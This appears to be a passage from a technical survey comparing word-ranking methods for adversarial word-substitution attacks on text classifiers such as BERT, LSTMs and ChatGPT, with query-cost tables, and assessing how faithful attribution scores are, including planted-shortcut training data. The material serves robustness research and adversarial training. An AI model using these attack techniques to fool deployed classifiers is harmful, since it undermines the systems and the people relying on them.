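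If the vocabulary is a fair guide to ordinary sentences, the attack could change five or six words in a 20-word sentence, and fewer once the other rules are applied. Most of the words in a ranking of all 20 would then be ones the attack skips. The query counts of Yoo and colleagues are consistent with this. With BERT, MR and GloVe substitutes, the random-order attack used an average of only 12 queries, so it can't have had many candidates to test.

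Berger and colleagues then attacked BERT with and without the rules. Without them, the attack could use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours, regardless of the effect on grammar or meaning. The table gives the results for MR. "Best" means the attack tested every substitute for a word and kept the most damaging one. "Random" means it tried one substitute, chosen at random, and kept it if it helped. "Farthest" means it tried only the substitute least similar to the original word.

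| Order of words | Choice of substitute | Success, strict rules | Success, no rules | Words changed, no rules | Queries, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder ranking | Best | 17.8% | 99.6% | 16.6% | 153.8 |
| Random | Best | 16.8% | 99.6% | 20.2% | 172.8 |
| Random | Farthest | 12.3% | 78.3% | 27.1% | 10.6 |
| Random | Random | 11.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 12.2 |
| Full greedy search | Best | 20.6% | 100.0% | 9.2% | 1,111.5 |

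Ranking the words raised the success rate by one percentage point over random order with strict rules, and not at all without rules. On SNLI without rules, both orders reached 100%, but the attack changed 6.5% of words under the ranking and 8.7% under random order. Order had little effect on success with strict rules because the attack had too few changes to choose from, and none without rules because it had so many that almost any order eventually worked.

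Both orders succeeded on nearly every text, so their shares of changed words can be compared directly. In a 20-word sentence, the ranked attack changed about 3.3 words, the random one about 4.0, and full greedy search fewer than two. The placeholder ranking therefore closed only about a third of the gap between random order and full greedy search.

Choosing a good substitute mattered far more than choosing the position. When the attack kept a random order but stopped testing every substitute, its success rate without rules fell from 99.6% to 68.3%. This supports the previous section's suggestion that an attack can make up for a bad ranking by testing its replacements, though testing takes many more queries.

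These figures also suggest that a limit on changes can't fully explain the low success rate of TextFooler's random attack. If a random attack needs about four words on average, many sentences should flip after three or fewer, yet TextFooler's random picks succeeded on only 20.6%. However, TextFooler's rules excluded many of the neighbours that Berger and colleagues allowed as substitutes, so each of its changes probably affected the classifier less. Matching the limit text by text, or spending some picks on stop words, would also lower the figure. Giving TextFooler's random attack a full pass would settle the question, but Jin and colleagues didn't report such a test.

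### Two more ablations

Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, adapted TextFooler to named-entity recognition, in which a model labels the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Their attack keeps the name unchanged and replaces words around it until the model mislabels the name. For example, in "The Republic of China bought flowers", changing "bought" to "purchased" made BERT recognise only "China" as the name.

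On a standard set of news sentences, removing the ranking cut the attack's success rate from 37.3% to 9.5%. The share of attacks that caused only part of a name to be mislabelled fell from 52.8% to 20.1%. This looks like TextFooler's result, but Dirkson and colleagues don't say how many words the unranked attack was allowed to change. Dirkson's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge discovery from patient forums* (2022), reports the same experiment and doesn't give this number either.

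The share of words changed fell from 13.8% with the ranking to 6.9% without it, more likely because the unranked attack succeeded only on easy sentences, where one change was enough, and the harder ones dropped out of the average. Dirkson and colleagues inferred instead that the unranked attacks needed fewer changes to succeed. That would be strange for an attack that chooses words at random, and in the experiments of Yoo and colleagues, random order changed more words than the placeholder ranking in all 15 settings. An early stop would produce exactly the pattern Dirkson and colleagues found. A full pass could produce it too, but only if it lost three-quarters of its successes, far more than any full pass lost in the other experiments.

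Limiting an attack to a few words can have a large effect on this task. In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues used a gradient-based ranking on the same dataset and varied the number of words the attack could change. The attack succeeded on 36% of sentences with one word, 45% with two and 54% with three. They didn't test a random order.

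The conditions are clearer in *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The attack has access only to the classifier's final label and ranks words with LIME. With BERT as the target and a limit of 1,000 queries per text, replacing this ranking with a random order had the following effect.

| Dataset | Success, ranked | Success, random | Words changed, ranked / random | Queries, ranked / random |
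|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 39.3% | 30.1% | 5.6% / 6.1% | 153.3 / 157.2 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 36.5% | 32.1% | 5.9% / 6.4% | 132.5 / 148.1 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the losses as 9% and 6%, but their figures for SST-2 give a loss of 4.4 points.

Both orders had the same query limit, but it probably stopped few attacks, since the average query counts are far below 1,000. The limit on changed words was stricter, because an attack counted as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words. In an 18-word sentence, the average length reported for MR, this allows one change. LimeAttack keeps its earlier changes as it moves from word to word, so a wrong first choice can use up that one change.

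Given such a tight limit, the loss of 9.2 points on MR is surprisingly small compared with TextFooler's 66. One reason may be that a ranking based on labels alone is less accurate than one based on probabilities, so replacing it with a random order weakens the attack less.

### What a success rate can hide

Two rankings with the same success rate may still differ in how many words they change, which matters to an attacker. When Yoo and colleagues attacked an LSTM on MR with WordNet substitutes, the placeholder ranking succeeded on 72.0% of sentences and random order on 71.8%. On the texts that every method attacked successfully, the placeholder ranking changed 13% of the words and random order 16%. Across all 15 settings the averages were 7.8% and 9.7%, so random order changed nearly a quarter more words. The difference could be larger on harder texts, which these averages leave out.

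Deletion and gradient rankings can score the same but lead an attack to change different amounts of text. Against the LSTM on Yelp with GloVe substitutes, the placeholder and gradient rankings tied at 49.3%, but the gradient attack changed 7.1% of the words and the placeholder attack changed 5.8%.

Random order also provides a baseline for judging small differences in success. The placeholder's average lead over the gradient was 2.7 points, which is large compared with its lead of only 4.1 over random order. The gradient therefore provided about a third of the placeholder's benefit over random order, or about three-fifths without the odd HowNet result for BERT on SNLI. Measured by words changed, it provided about four-fifths.

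Reporting success at several limits can reveal differences that a single success rate hides. Yoo and colleagues varied the query limit and found that random order beat the placeholder and deletion rankings only at the smallest limits, where those rankings had used their queries to score words before changing any. If the limit is instead on the number of changed words, a good ranking should lead random order after the first few changes, and the gap should then shrink as the attack runs out of words to try.

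## What does each ranking cost, and when is the gradient the better choice?

A gradient ranking requires white-box access to the model, but it takes less computation than a deletion ranking, and the difference grows with the length of the text. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a gradient ranking, which needs one of each, takes about as much as three queries. A deletion ranking needs 150 queries for a 150-word review.

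### Queries per successful attack

When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with GloVe substitutes, the attacks using placeholder and gradient rankings both succeeded on 33.2% of reviews. The placeholder attack averaged 187 queries per success, and the gradient attack averaged 55. Plain deletion averaged 189 and succeeded on 33.7%.

The table gives the average queries per success in all 15 settings, with the placeholder ranking first and the gradient ranking second.

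| Classifier and data | GloVe | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 187 / 55 | 232 / 94 | 344 / 189 |
| BERT, MR | 28 / 14 | 40 / 24 | 58 / 46 |
| BERT, SNLI | 22 / 5 | 30 / 10 | 47 / 25 |
| LSTM, Yelp | 133 / 56 | 204 / 97 | 222 / 215 |
| LSTM, MR | 27 / 10 | 36 / 18 | 51 / 36 |

With BERT on Yelp, attacks that ranked words by gradient used 132 to 155 fewer queries than those that ranked them by deletion, depending on the source of substitutes. That difference is close to the number of words in an average review, as expected if it comes from the ranking step.

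The gradient attack's saving fell to only seven queries with the LSTM on Yelp and HowNet substitutes. It also changed more words than the placeholder attack, and each extra word takes many queries to test because HowNet offers many substitutes. A worse ranking can therefore add enough queries during the search to offset most of those saved in the ranking step.

These averages cover only successful attacks. A failed attack has tried every permitted substitute at every position, which takes about the same number of queries under either ranking. Over a whole batch of texts, the gradient therefore probably reduces queries by a smaller percentage than in the table.

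The case for the gradient is strongest when the query limit is tight. At the smallest limits that Yoo and colleagues tested, the gradient ranking outperformed the placeholder and deletion rankings, but so did random order.

On short texts, it may be better not to rank the words. When attacking BERT on SNLI with GloVe substitutes, full greedy search used an average of 7 queries and succeeded on 19.8% of examples. The placeholder ranking used 22 and succeeded on 19.3%. So few words had a permitted substitute that testing all the substitutes took fewer queries than scoring all the words.

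The number of queries also doesn't directly determine how long a deletion ranking takes, because the shortened texts don't depend on one another and a graphics processor can run many of them at once. Running them together doesn't reduce the bill for an attacker who pays an online service for each query.

### Faster attacks for adversarial training

Yoo and Qi designed their attack, A2T, for adversarial training, which needs thousands of altered texts in each round. To make the attack faster, they ranked words by gradient and replaced TextFooler's large sentence encoder with a smaller one. TextFooler's encoder, which it uses to check meaning, can use up to 9 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the smaller one needs about a tenth as much. Yoo and Qi timed three attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with BERT as the target.

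| Attack | Total time | Time per review |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, deletion ranking | 17,268 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| TextFooler, gradient ranking | 8,760 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| A2T | 5,988 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The first two rows differ only in how words are ranked, so using the gradient roughly halved the running time. This reduction is smaller than the drop from 187 to 55 queries in the earlier experiment, partly because TextFooler also spends time finding substitutes and checking their meaning.

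Yoo and Qi didn't report a success rate for TextFooler with the gradient ranking, so their timing experiment doesn't show whether the gradient lowered it. They relied on the 2020 comparison for evidence that the two rankings have similar success rates. A2T succeeded on 42.9% of IMDB reviews, and the original TextFooler succeeded on 85.0%. Most of that gap could come from A2T's stricter rules on meaning, so the gap is weak evidence about the rankings.

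A2T's lower success rate reduces its speed advantage in training. When A2T fails on a review, the training procedure tries others until it has enough adversarial texts. A2T was nearly three times as fast as TextFooler per review attacked. If the timed runs had the success rates above, TextFooler took about 20 seconds per adversarial text and A2T about 14, which makes A2T only about one and a half times as fast. A2T's adversarial texts may be more useful, though, since its stricter rules should produce fewer texts whose true label has changed.

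Training on A2T's texts made BERT more robust on IMDB. A2T's success rate fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, TextFooler's from 85.0% to 66.0%, and PWWS's from 87.5% to 70.9%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49%. But TextFooler's success rate barely changed on MR, from 91.6% to 90.6%, and it rose on Yelp, from 55.9% to 57.9%.

An attack that uses a gradient ranking can therefore find adversarial texts that are useful for training. Yoo and Qi didn't train a second model on texts from the same attack with a deletion ranking, so slower attacks might produce better training data.

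### Making deletion cheaper

An attacker without gradients can make fewer queries to the classifier by deleting several words at once. BinarySelect, which Ghosh and Rusert introduced in 2025, works like a binary search. It deletes each half of the text in turn, selects the half whose deletion lowers the correct label's probability more, and repeats the process on that half until one word remains.

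In "a dull but oddly moving film", the search would first compare removing "a dull but" with removing "oddly moving film". The second removal lowers the classifier's score more, so the search would then compare "oddly" with "moving film", and then "moving" with "film". These three comparisons take six queries, the same number as deleting the six words one at a time. On a 215-word review, the average length in IMDB, finding a word takes about 16 queries instead of 215.

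The search can discard the half that contains the most important word at an early step, because the effects of a strongly positive word and a strongly negative one in the same half may cancel. One advantage of removing groups is that it can detect two redundant words in the same half, but only until a later division separates them.

BinarySelect also finds only one word per search, so it has to search again for each additional word the attack needs. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* tested it on IMDB against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. BinarySelect used 484 queries, compared with 425 for deleting each word in turn. Its successful attacks changed about 9% of the words, or 19 in an average review. At 16 queries each, 19 separate searches would take about 300 queries, more than the 215 needed to score every word once.

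The same paper introduced Hybrid Select, which divides the text into parts but switches to single words when a part is shorter than a set share of the original, usually 10%. With three parts at each step, it narrows a 215-word review to parts of about 72 words, then 24, then 8, and then deletes those eight words one by one. A sentence-level version begins by removing each sentence in turn, to avoid cutting sentences in half. Another version, Dynamic Select, uses separate validation texts to learn how many parts work best for texts of each length.

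The table compares these methods on IMDB. The attacks used WordNet synonyms, and the query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Selection method | DistilBERT: success | Queries | Words changed | Llama 3: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | 99% | 425 | 7% | 98% | 430 | 7% |
| BinarySelect | 98% | 484 | 9% | 98% | 547 | 10% |
| Hybrid, three parts | 98% | 392 | 8% | 100% | 427 | 10% |
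| Hybrid, sentences first, then three parts | 98% | 362 | 9% | 97% | 454 | 10% |
| Dynamic and Hybrid combined | 99% | 395 | 8% | 98% | 415 | 9% |

The paper's headline saving of up to 25.82% is relative to BinarySelect. Compared with deleting each word in turn, the sentence-level method used 15% fewer queries on DistilBERT (362 instead of 425). But it changed 9% of the words instead of 7%, which makes the attack easier for a reader to notice.

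With Llama 3, the best saving was 15 queries out of 430, or about 3%, and the sentence-level method used more queries than ordinary deletion. The paper says the three-part method slightly reduced the number of edits on Llama 3, but its figures show an increase from 7% to 10%.

Even if ranking the words took no queries, the attack would still need many to test synonyms. If the successfully attacked reviews were of average length, scoring every word accounted for about half of the 425 queries on DistilBERT. Using a gradient would save nearly all of those scoring queries, far more than any version of Hybrid Select saved.

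An attacker can also save queries by taking the scores from a different model. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) trained a separate attention network that scores all the words in one pass without querying the target. They multiplied each attention score by an estimate of how much a synonym could lower the correct label's probability. To estimate this with few queries, they grouped similar altered texts and tested one from each group.

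Against BERT on IMDB, their attack used 563 queries and succeeded on 96.4% of reviews. PWWS, with the same source of synonyms, used 1,584 queries and succeeded on 97.5%. Their attack also changed more words, 7.5% compared with 5.2%. Ranking words by attention scores alone gave a 94.0% success rate, compared with 90.5% for random order, so most of the attack's success didn't depend on those scores.

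### Attackers who see only labels

Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so an attacker who sees only labels would give most words a score of zero. LimeAttack, the attack by Zhu and colleagues, therefore uses LIME. Masking several random words at once changes the label more often, and LIME fits its linear model to the resulting labels:

predicted label = θ_0 + θ_1p_1 + … + θ_np_n

Here p_i is 1 if the i-th word is present and 0 if it is masked, and the coefficient θ_i is that word's importance. Altered texts closer to the original get more weight in the fit.

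LimeAttack uses one altered text per word, so its ranking takes as many queries as ordinary deletion. But it has to estimate n + 1 coefficients from n labels, so many different sets of coefficients could fit equally well. Its penalty favours sets with few non-zero coefficients, but the ranking can only be rough. If none of the altered texts changes the label, the method has no information for ranking the words.

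A rough ranking was still useful. With a limit of 100 queries, LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2% of MR sentences against BERT, while four other label-only attacks succeeded on 26.5% to 27.0%. In a smaller test on 100 MR sentences, it succeeded on 25% against ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). It needed no probabilities or gradients from either model.

The missing probabilities add more queries to the search for substitutes than to the ranking. Without a query limit, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.6% of MR sentences against BERT, using an average of 821 queries. TextFooler, which uses probabilities, succeeded on 46.5% with 51 queries. MR sentences average 18 words, so the ranking can account for only about 18 of LimeAttack's 821 queries. Most of the rest probably went to testing substitutes without probabilities to show which ones had brought the label closer to changing.

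When probabilities are available, LIME has no clear advantage over deletion. Zhu and colleagues tested each ranking in the same probability-based attack on MR. Against BERT, the attacks were almost equally successful, but the attack changed 17.4% of the words with LIME and 16.3% with deletion. The pattern was the same for the CNN and LSTM, with gaps of half a percentage point.

Fazla and colleagues chose between LIME and BERT-Attack's logit score for each of 15 combinations of task and classifier in BeamAttack. They chose LIME for three (BERT on fact-checking, and BERT and RoBERTa on detecting biased news) and the logit score for the other 12. They based these choices on trials with only 10 to 50 texts and were adjusting other settings at the same time, so the choices are weak evidence that LIME was better in those three cases.

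LIME needed the most extra queries on short texts. The fact-checking texts average 47 words, so at 500 samples per text, LIME used more than ten times as many queries as the logit score to rank their words. The difference was much smaller on the news articles, which average 314 words.

### Borrowing gradients from another model

An attacker who can't compute the target's gradients may be able to train or download a similar classifier and use its gradients instead. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) lists this as an established technique for attacking image classifiers. For text, the attacker could rank the words with the substitute model, without querying the target, and then test replacements on the target.

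Borrowing a ranking from another model should be easier than making a whole adversarial text on one model that also fools another. When Maheshwary and colleagues applied texts made for BERT to an LSTM, the LSTM's accuracy on IMDB fell only from 90.9% to 72.9%. A borrowed ranking only has to put roughly the right words near the top, because the attack can correct for some mistakes when it tests replacements on the target.

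The attention scores in that work came from a model trained on a different dataset from the target, but they still ranked words better than chance. Similarly, the Polish experiment described earlier used a SHAP ranking from a small classifier to attack large language models. These results show that a ranking from one model can be useful against another, but neither experiment transferred a gradient ranking. A gradient may transfer less well because it depends on the substitute model's exact slope near each word.

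### Letting the gradient narrow the search

An attacker can also use gradients to find promising changes and then run the classifier to check them. HotFlip does this with beam search. For each partly altered text it keeps, it computes a gradient and uses it to estimate the effect of each possible change. It applies the changes with the highest estimates, then runs the classifier on the new texts to see whether the label has changed and to get the next gradients.

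HotFlip needs at most about 80 forward and 80 backward passes when it keeps eight texts at each step and makes up to ten changes. The query-based beam search that Yoo and colleagues tested runs the classifier on every candidate. It also kept eight texts at each step, and used an average of 5,546 queries per success against BERT on Yelp with GloVe substitutes. It succeeded on 42.7% of reviews, compared with 33.2% for the gradient ranking. HotFlip's estimates would make such a search much faster, but some of the additional success might disappear where the estimates are wrong.

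Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, used gradients to choose the positions and queries to choose the replacements. Their attack repeats four steps until it succeeds or reaches its limit on changed words:

1. Compute the L2 norm of the gradient at each word.
2. Select the five words with the largest norms.
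3. Run the classifier on every combination of permitted replacements for those words.
4. Keep the best combination and compute new gradients.

Testing combinations lets the attack find changes that work only together, but it can take a lot of computation. If all five words had 15 substitutes, there would be 16^5, or about a million, combinations. The attack is practical only when most words have far fewer substitutes or the code doesn't test every combination.

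Lei and colleagues compared their method with full greedy search and with an attack that chose replacements from gradient estimates alone. All three attacked a CNN, used the same substitutes, and could change up to 20% of the words.

| Data | Greedy search, queries only | Gradient only | Gradient, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake and real news | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Spam emails | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
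| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

The combined method had the highest success rate on all three datasets and took about a quarter as long as greedy search. Gradients alone did poorly, which suggests they were much more useful for finding where to make changes than for predicting the effect of a particular replacement.

Unusually, Lei and colleagues left dropout on during the attack, so the CNN randomly ignored 5% of its internal values on each run. They point out that this noise can hide the effect of changing one word more easily than the effect of changing five. The combined method's advantage over greedy search may therefore come partly from changing several words at once. The comparison didn't include a version that selected the five words by deletion, which would have shown how much the gradient contributed.

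The paper also proves that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible effect if each additional change has a smaller effect when more words have already changed. Lei and colleagues showed that a simplified CNN and a very small recurrent network meet this condition. The guarantee applies to a search that measures the effect of each change, so it doesn't cover choosing positions by the size of the gradient.

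TextGrad, the attack by Hou and colleagues, has no separate ranking step. It gives each position a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the attack favours changing it. The possible replacements at each position also get numbers, which add up to 1. The attack uses gradients to adjust all these numbers together, then samples real texts from them. It can therefore favour a position because a good replacement is available there, which ranking by gradient norm can't do.

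TextGrad adjusts the numbers to reduce the margin between the original label's logit and the highest logit among the other labels. Once another label has the higher logit, this part of the objective becomes zero, and further adjustments can focus on making the text more fluent.

Against BERT on SST-2, TextGrad succeeded on 93.5% of texts, compared with 82.8% for TextFooler and 86.4% for BERT-Attack. But it took 3.65 seconds per text, while TextFooler took 1.03 and BERT-Attack took 1.69. An attack that uses gradients can be slower than one that doesn't, especially on short sentences, where deletion needs few queries. The attacks found replacements in different ways, so we can't tell from these figures how much of TextGrad's higher success rate came from optimising positions and replacements together.

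### Choosing between them

The gradient ranking is the better choice when an attacker has white-box access, the texts are long, and each word has only a few substitutes. Ranking then makes up a large part of the total computation, and the two rankings had nearly equal success rates in the synonym experiments. Adversarial training is often such a case, since the developer owns the model, needs thousands of altered texts, and can attack another text if one attack fails.

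Deletion is safer for measuring how robust a classifier is, because a missed attack makes the classifier look stronger than it is. Against BERT on Yelp with HowNet substitutes, the gradient ranking nearly halved the queries but succeeded about 15 percentage points less often than the placeholder ranking. A tester with more time could use PWWS, which succeeded about three points more often than the placeholder ranking but used 1,300 queries per success. Deletion also suits attacks that misspell or mask words.

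On short texts, the gradient saves few queries, so its speed matters little. A white-box attacker could run full greedy search instead if there are few substitutes. With BERT on MR and GloVe substitutes, greedy search used 35 queries per success, only seven more than the placeholder ranking, and succeeded slightly more often.

White-box attackers can also try the gradient ranking first, then repeat the attack with deletion only on the texts where the first attack fails. This would succeed on every text that either ranking can handle alone. In the HowNet example, 22.4% of the reviews would need the second attack. The saving would be smaller when most first attacks fail, as they did with GloVe substitutes, because the attacker would have to attack most of the texts twice.

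## Which score better shows what a classifier relies on?

The better score depends on the classifier. In the most direct test, researchers planted words in the training data that revealed the label, then checked which scores found them. With BERT, the gradient norm found the planted words almost every time and beat LIME, which removes random groups of words. With an LSTM, the gradient norm often missed them and LIME did much better. Many other comparisons favour removal-based scores, but they usually judge a score by removing words, which gives those scores an advantage.

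### Faithful or merely convincing

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies the words the classifier relied on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews containing "film" tend to be more positive than those containing "movie". It might label "a dull but oddly moving film" positive mainly because of "film". Highlighting "film" would then be the faithful explanation, even though people would find "moving" more plausible.

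In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person would need the question, so a plausible explanation would highlight words from it, but this model often hardly used them. So comparing an explanation with the words people would pick can't settle whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

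No explanation is likely to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it must leave something out. Critics can always find some text on which a given method goes wrong, so it is more useful to ask how often each method goes wrong, and on which models.

### Judging a ranking by removing words

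The usual test removes the top-ranked words and measures the effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes its two standard versions. With F as the probability of the predicted label,

comprehensiveness = F(full text) − F(text without the top k words)

sufficiency = F(full text) − F(top k words alone)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that matter should lower the predicted probability. It also has low sufficiency, because keeping only those words should leave the probability nearly unchanged. In the worked sentence, removing "moving" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.55, so a ranking that puts "moving" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.35 for k = 1.

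That number is also the deletion score of "moving". For a single word, comprehensiveness and deletion are the same calculation, so no ranking can score higher than deletion when k = 1. With larger k, another ranking can score higher, because deletion scores words one at a time and the test removes them together. Deletion still has an advantage over a gradient, which estimates something other than the effect of removing words.

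Ju and colleagues showed how much this matters by testing three removal-based scores on film-review sentences with BERT. The first is plain deletion. The second, Marg, replaces a word with likely alternatives and averages the results. The third, HEDGE, scores a phrase by replacing all the other words with padding. Higher numbers are better in every row.

| Test | Deletion | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
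| Delete the top words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the top words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pad the low-ranked words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method did best on the test that most resembled it. Marg's lead in the middle row is small, but Marg also did clearly better on a second measure that used the same replacements. The experiment didn't include a gradient score. Such a score resembles none of the three tests, so it would presumably have been at a disadvantage in all of them.

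A method can also do well on a test by searching for whatever scores highest. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words, with a limit of typically 1,000 runs of the model, and kept the set with the best sufficiency. This random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. They took this as a reason to search for explanations directly, which makes sense only if the test measures faithfulness.

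### Texts unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion, both as a score and as a test, is that it produces strange texts. Ordinary reviews rarely contain anything like "a dull but oddly film", so for a classifier trained on them this input is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training data. When deleting a word lowers the probability, the drop may be due partly to the oddity of the text and partly to the missing information.

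Hase and colleagues think this common version of the argument is incomplete. They say that, for one trained model, removing a word is clearly what caused the output to change. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to strange inputs may reflect something else.

Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves [MASK] by itself, an input that never appeared in this training, so the output depends largely on chance and on choices made before training. Suppose two such classifiers give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one gives a lone [MASK] 0.90 and the other 0.30, the word's importance score is 0.05 in the first and 0.65 in the second, even though both learned the same thing about "superb".

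The placeholder itself can have a large effect. When Hase and colleagues replaced the same random tokens in film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero vectors than with [MASK]. Both versions lack the same words, so the difference must come from how BERT reacts to the placeholder. Newer models have the same problem. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that masking or erasing important tokens often produced inputs that were out of distribution for a version of the language model Gemma trained to follow instructions.

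Explanations can look better on unfamiliar text. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were often higher when the texts came from a different source than the training data. They considered these higher scores misleading and recommend comparing every result with the result for a random ranking, because all rankings will look good if removing any word strongly changes the model's output.

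Gradients avoid this problem because they use the original text. But they measure the response to a tiny change, and a user usually wants to know what would happen without the word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes both concerns in its definition of faithfulness. A score must predict the effects of the changes it is meant to describe, and training must have prepared the model for those changes. Gradients can fail the first requirement and removal can fail the second, but not for every model. In a linear model, a gradient predicts the effect of removal perfectly, and developers can train a model on texts with missing words.

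### Filling the gap, or training with gaps

One fix is to replace the word with others that fit the context and average the classifier's outputs, weighted by how likely each word is. For "a dull but oddly ___ film", suppose a language model assigns probability 0.5 to "touching", 0.3 to "funny" and 0.2 to "boring", and the classifier's positive probabilities for the three sentences are 0.87, 0.89 and 0.20. The weighted average is 0.74, so "moving" scores 0.16, compared with 0.35 under deletion.

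Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply this idea to models that write text. They score a token in the prompt by

A = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

They get the lower probability by putting every token in the model's vocabulary in that position and weighting each result by how well the token fits the words on both sides. The model supplies all the probabilities itself, so the method needs no placeholder. But it takes a lot of computation, because a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens.

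This score differs slightly from deletion because it measures the information a word adds to the rest of the text. If the context makes a word easy to guess, the alternatives are mostly that word or close equivalents, so its score is near zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

Filling gaps with likely words also did badly in the experiment by Hase and colleagues, where accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best placeholder. They treated low accuracy as a sign that the inputs were out of distribution, but the new words may simply have changed the correct label. They hid up to 80% of the tokens, so BERT had to fill in much of each sentence and could easily have turned a positive review into a fluent negative one. If the classifier then correctly called the new text negative, it would be marked wrong because the label still described the original.

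Another approach is to remove the words ranked as important from the training data and train a new model. If it performs much worse, the words are taken to have mattered. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* points out that the new model may learn to use other words that carry the same information, which makes a faithful ranking look bad. The result also describes the new model rather than the original one, which the user wanted to explain.

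Hase and colleagues instead trained the original classifier on masked text, adding a copy of each training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden and its label unchanged. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on texts with hidden words rose by as much as 22.9 points. The differences between placeholders almost disappeared.

This training also changed how removal compared with gradients. The next table gives comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for LIME and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

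| Data | LIME, normal training | Integrated gradients, normal training | LIME, masked training | Integrated gradients, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.3 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 16.8 | 36.3 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 26.5 | 34.0 | 20.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 15.5 | 28.6 | 11.8 |

LIME's average lead shrank from 29 points to 19, so about a third of its advantage seems to have depended on how the classifier reacted to unfamiliar inputs. The rest could mean that LIME is more faithful, but LIME and the test hid words in the same way, so the comparison is still circular. Hase and colleagues also found that plain gradients did much worse than the other methods on film-review sentences. However, they summed each gradient's entries instead of taking the norm, and this choice matters a great deal.

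*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a more basic doubt. A repair that makes the altered texts familiar to the model removes one reason to distrust the test, but someone still has to argue that the test measures faithfulness.

### Planting the answer in the data

A better test would use a classifier whose reasons are already known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to build one. The researchers took three datasets (short film-review sentences, long IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not) and enlarged each by 20% with altered texts. Into these they inserted made-up tokens that determined the label, so a classifier could learn a shortcut. They tried three kinds:

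- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the shortcuts that need two tokens, they also scattered single tokens through some of the original texts without changing the labels, so the classifier couldn't rely on either token alone to predict the label.

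They checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, BERT and a bidirectional LSTM were at least 99.7% accurate, while the same kinds of classifier trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have decided the label. A faithful ranking should put those tokens first, which can be checked without removing anything from the text.

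The table shows the percentage of planted tokens that each score ranked at the top, meaning the top word for the single-token shortcut and the top two words for the other shortcuts. Each figure is an average over the three datasets. A random ranking found about 5%.

| Score | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 99 | 95 | 99 | 77 | 51 | 53 |
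| Mean of gradient entries | 41 | 42 | 42 | 37 | 33 | 36 |
| Gradient times embedding | 43 | 45 | 43 | 100 | 60 | 87 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline | 80 | 57 | 60 | 100 | 78 | 86 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 99 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 78 | 77 |

With BERT, the gradient norm was nearly perfect, and the L1 and L2 norms gave the same results. Taking the mean of the gradient's entries instead cut the success rate by more than half. A sum ranks words in the same order as a mean, so Hase and colleagues' poor result for plain gradients is weak evidence about the norm.

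The order was nearly reversed for the LSTM. Gradient times embedding, one of the worst scores for BERT, found every single-token shortcut, while the norm typically found only one token of each two-token shortcut. The researchers suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they didn't test this.

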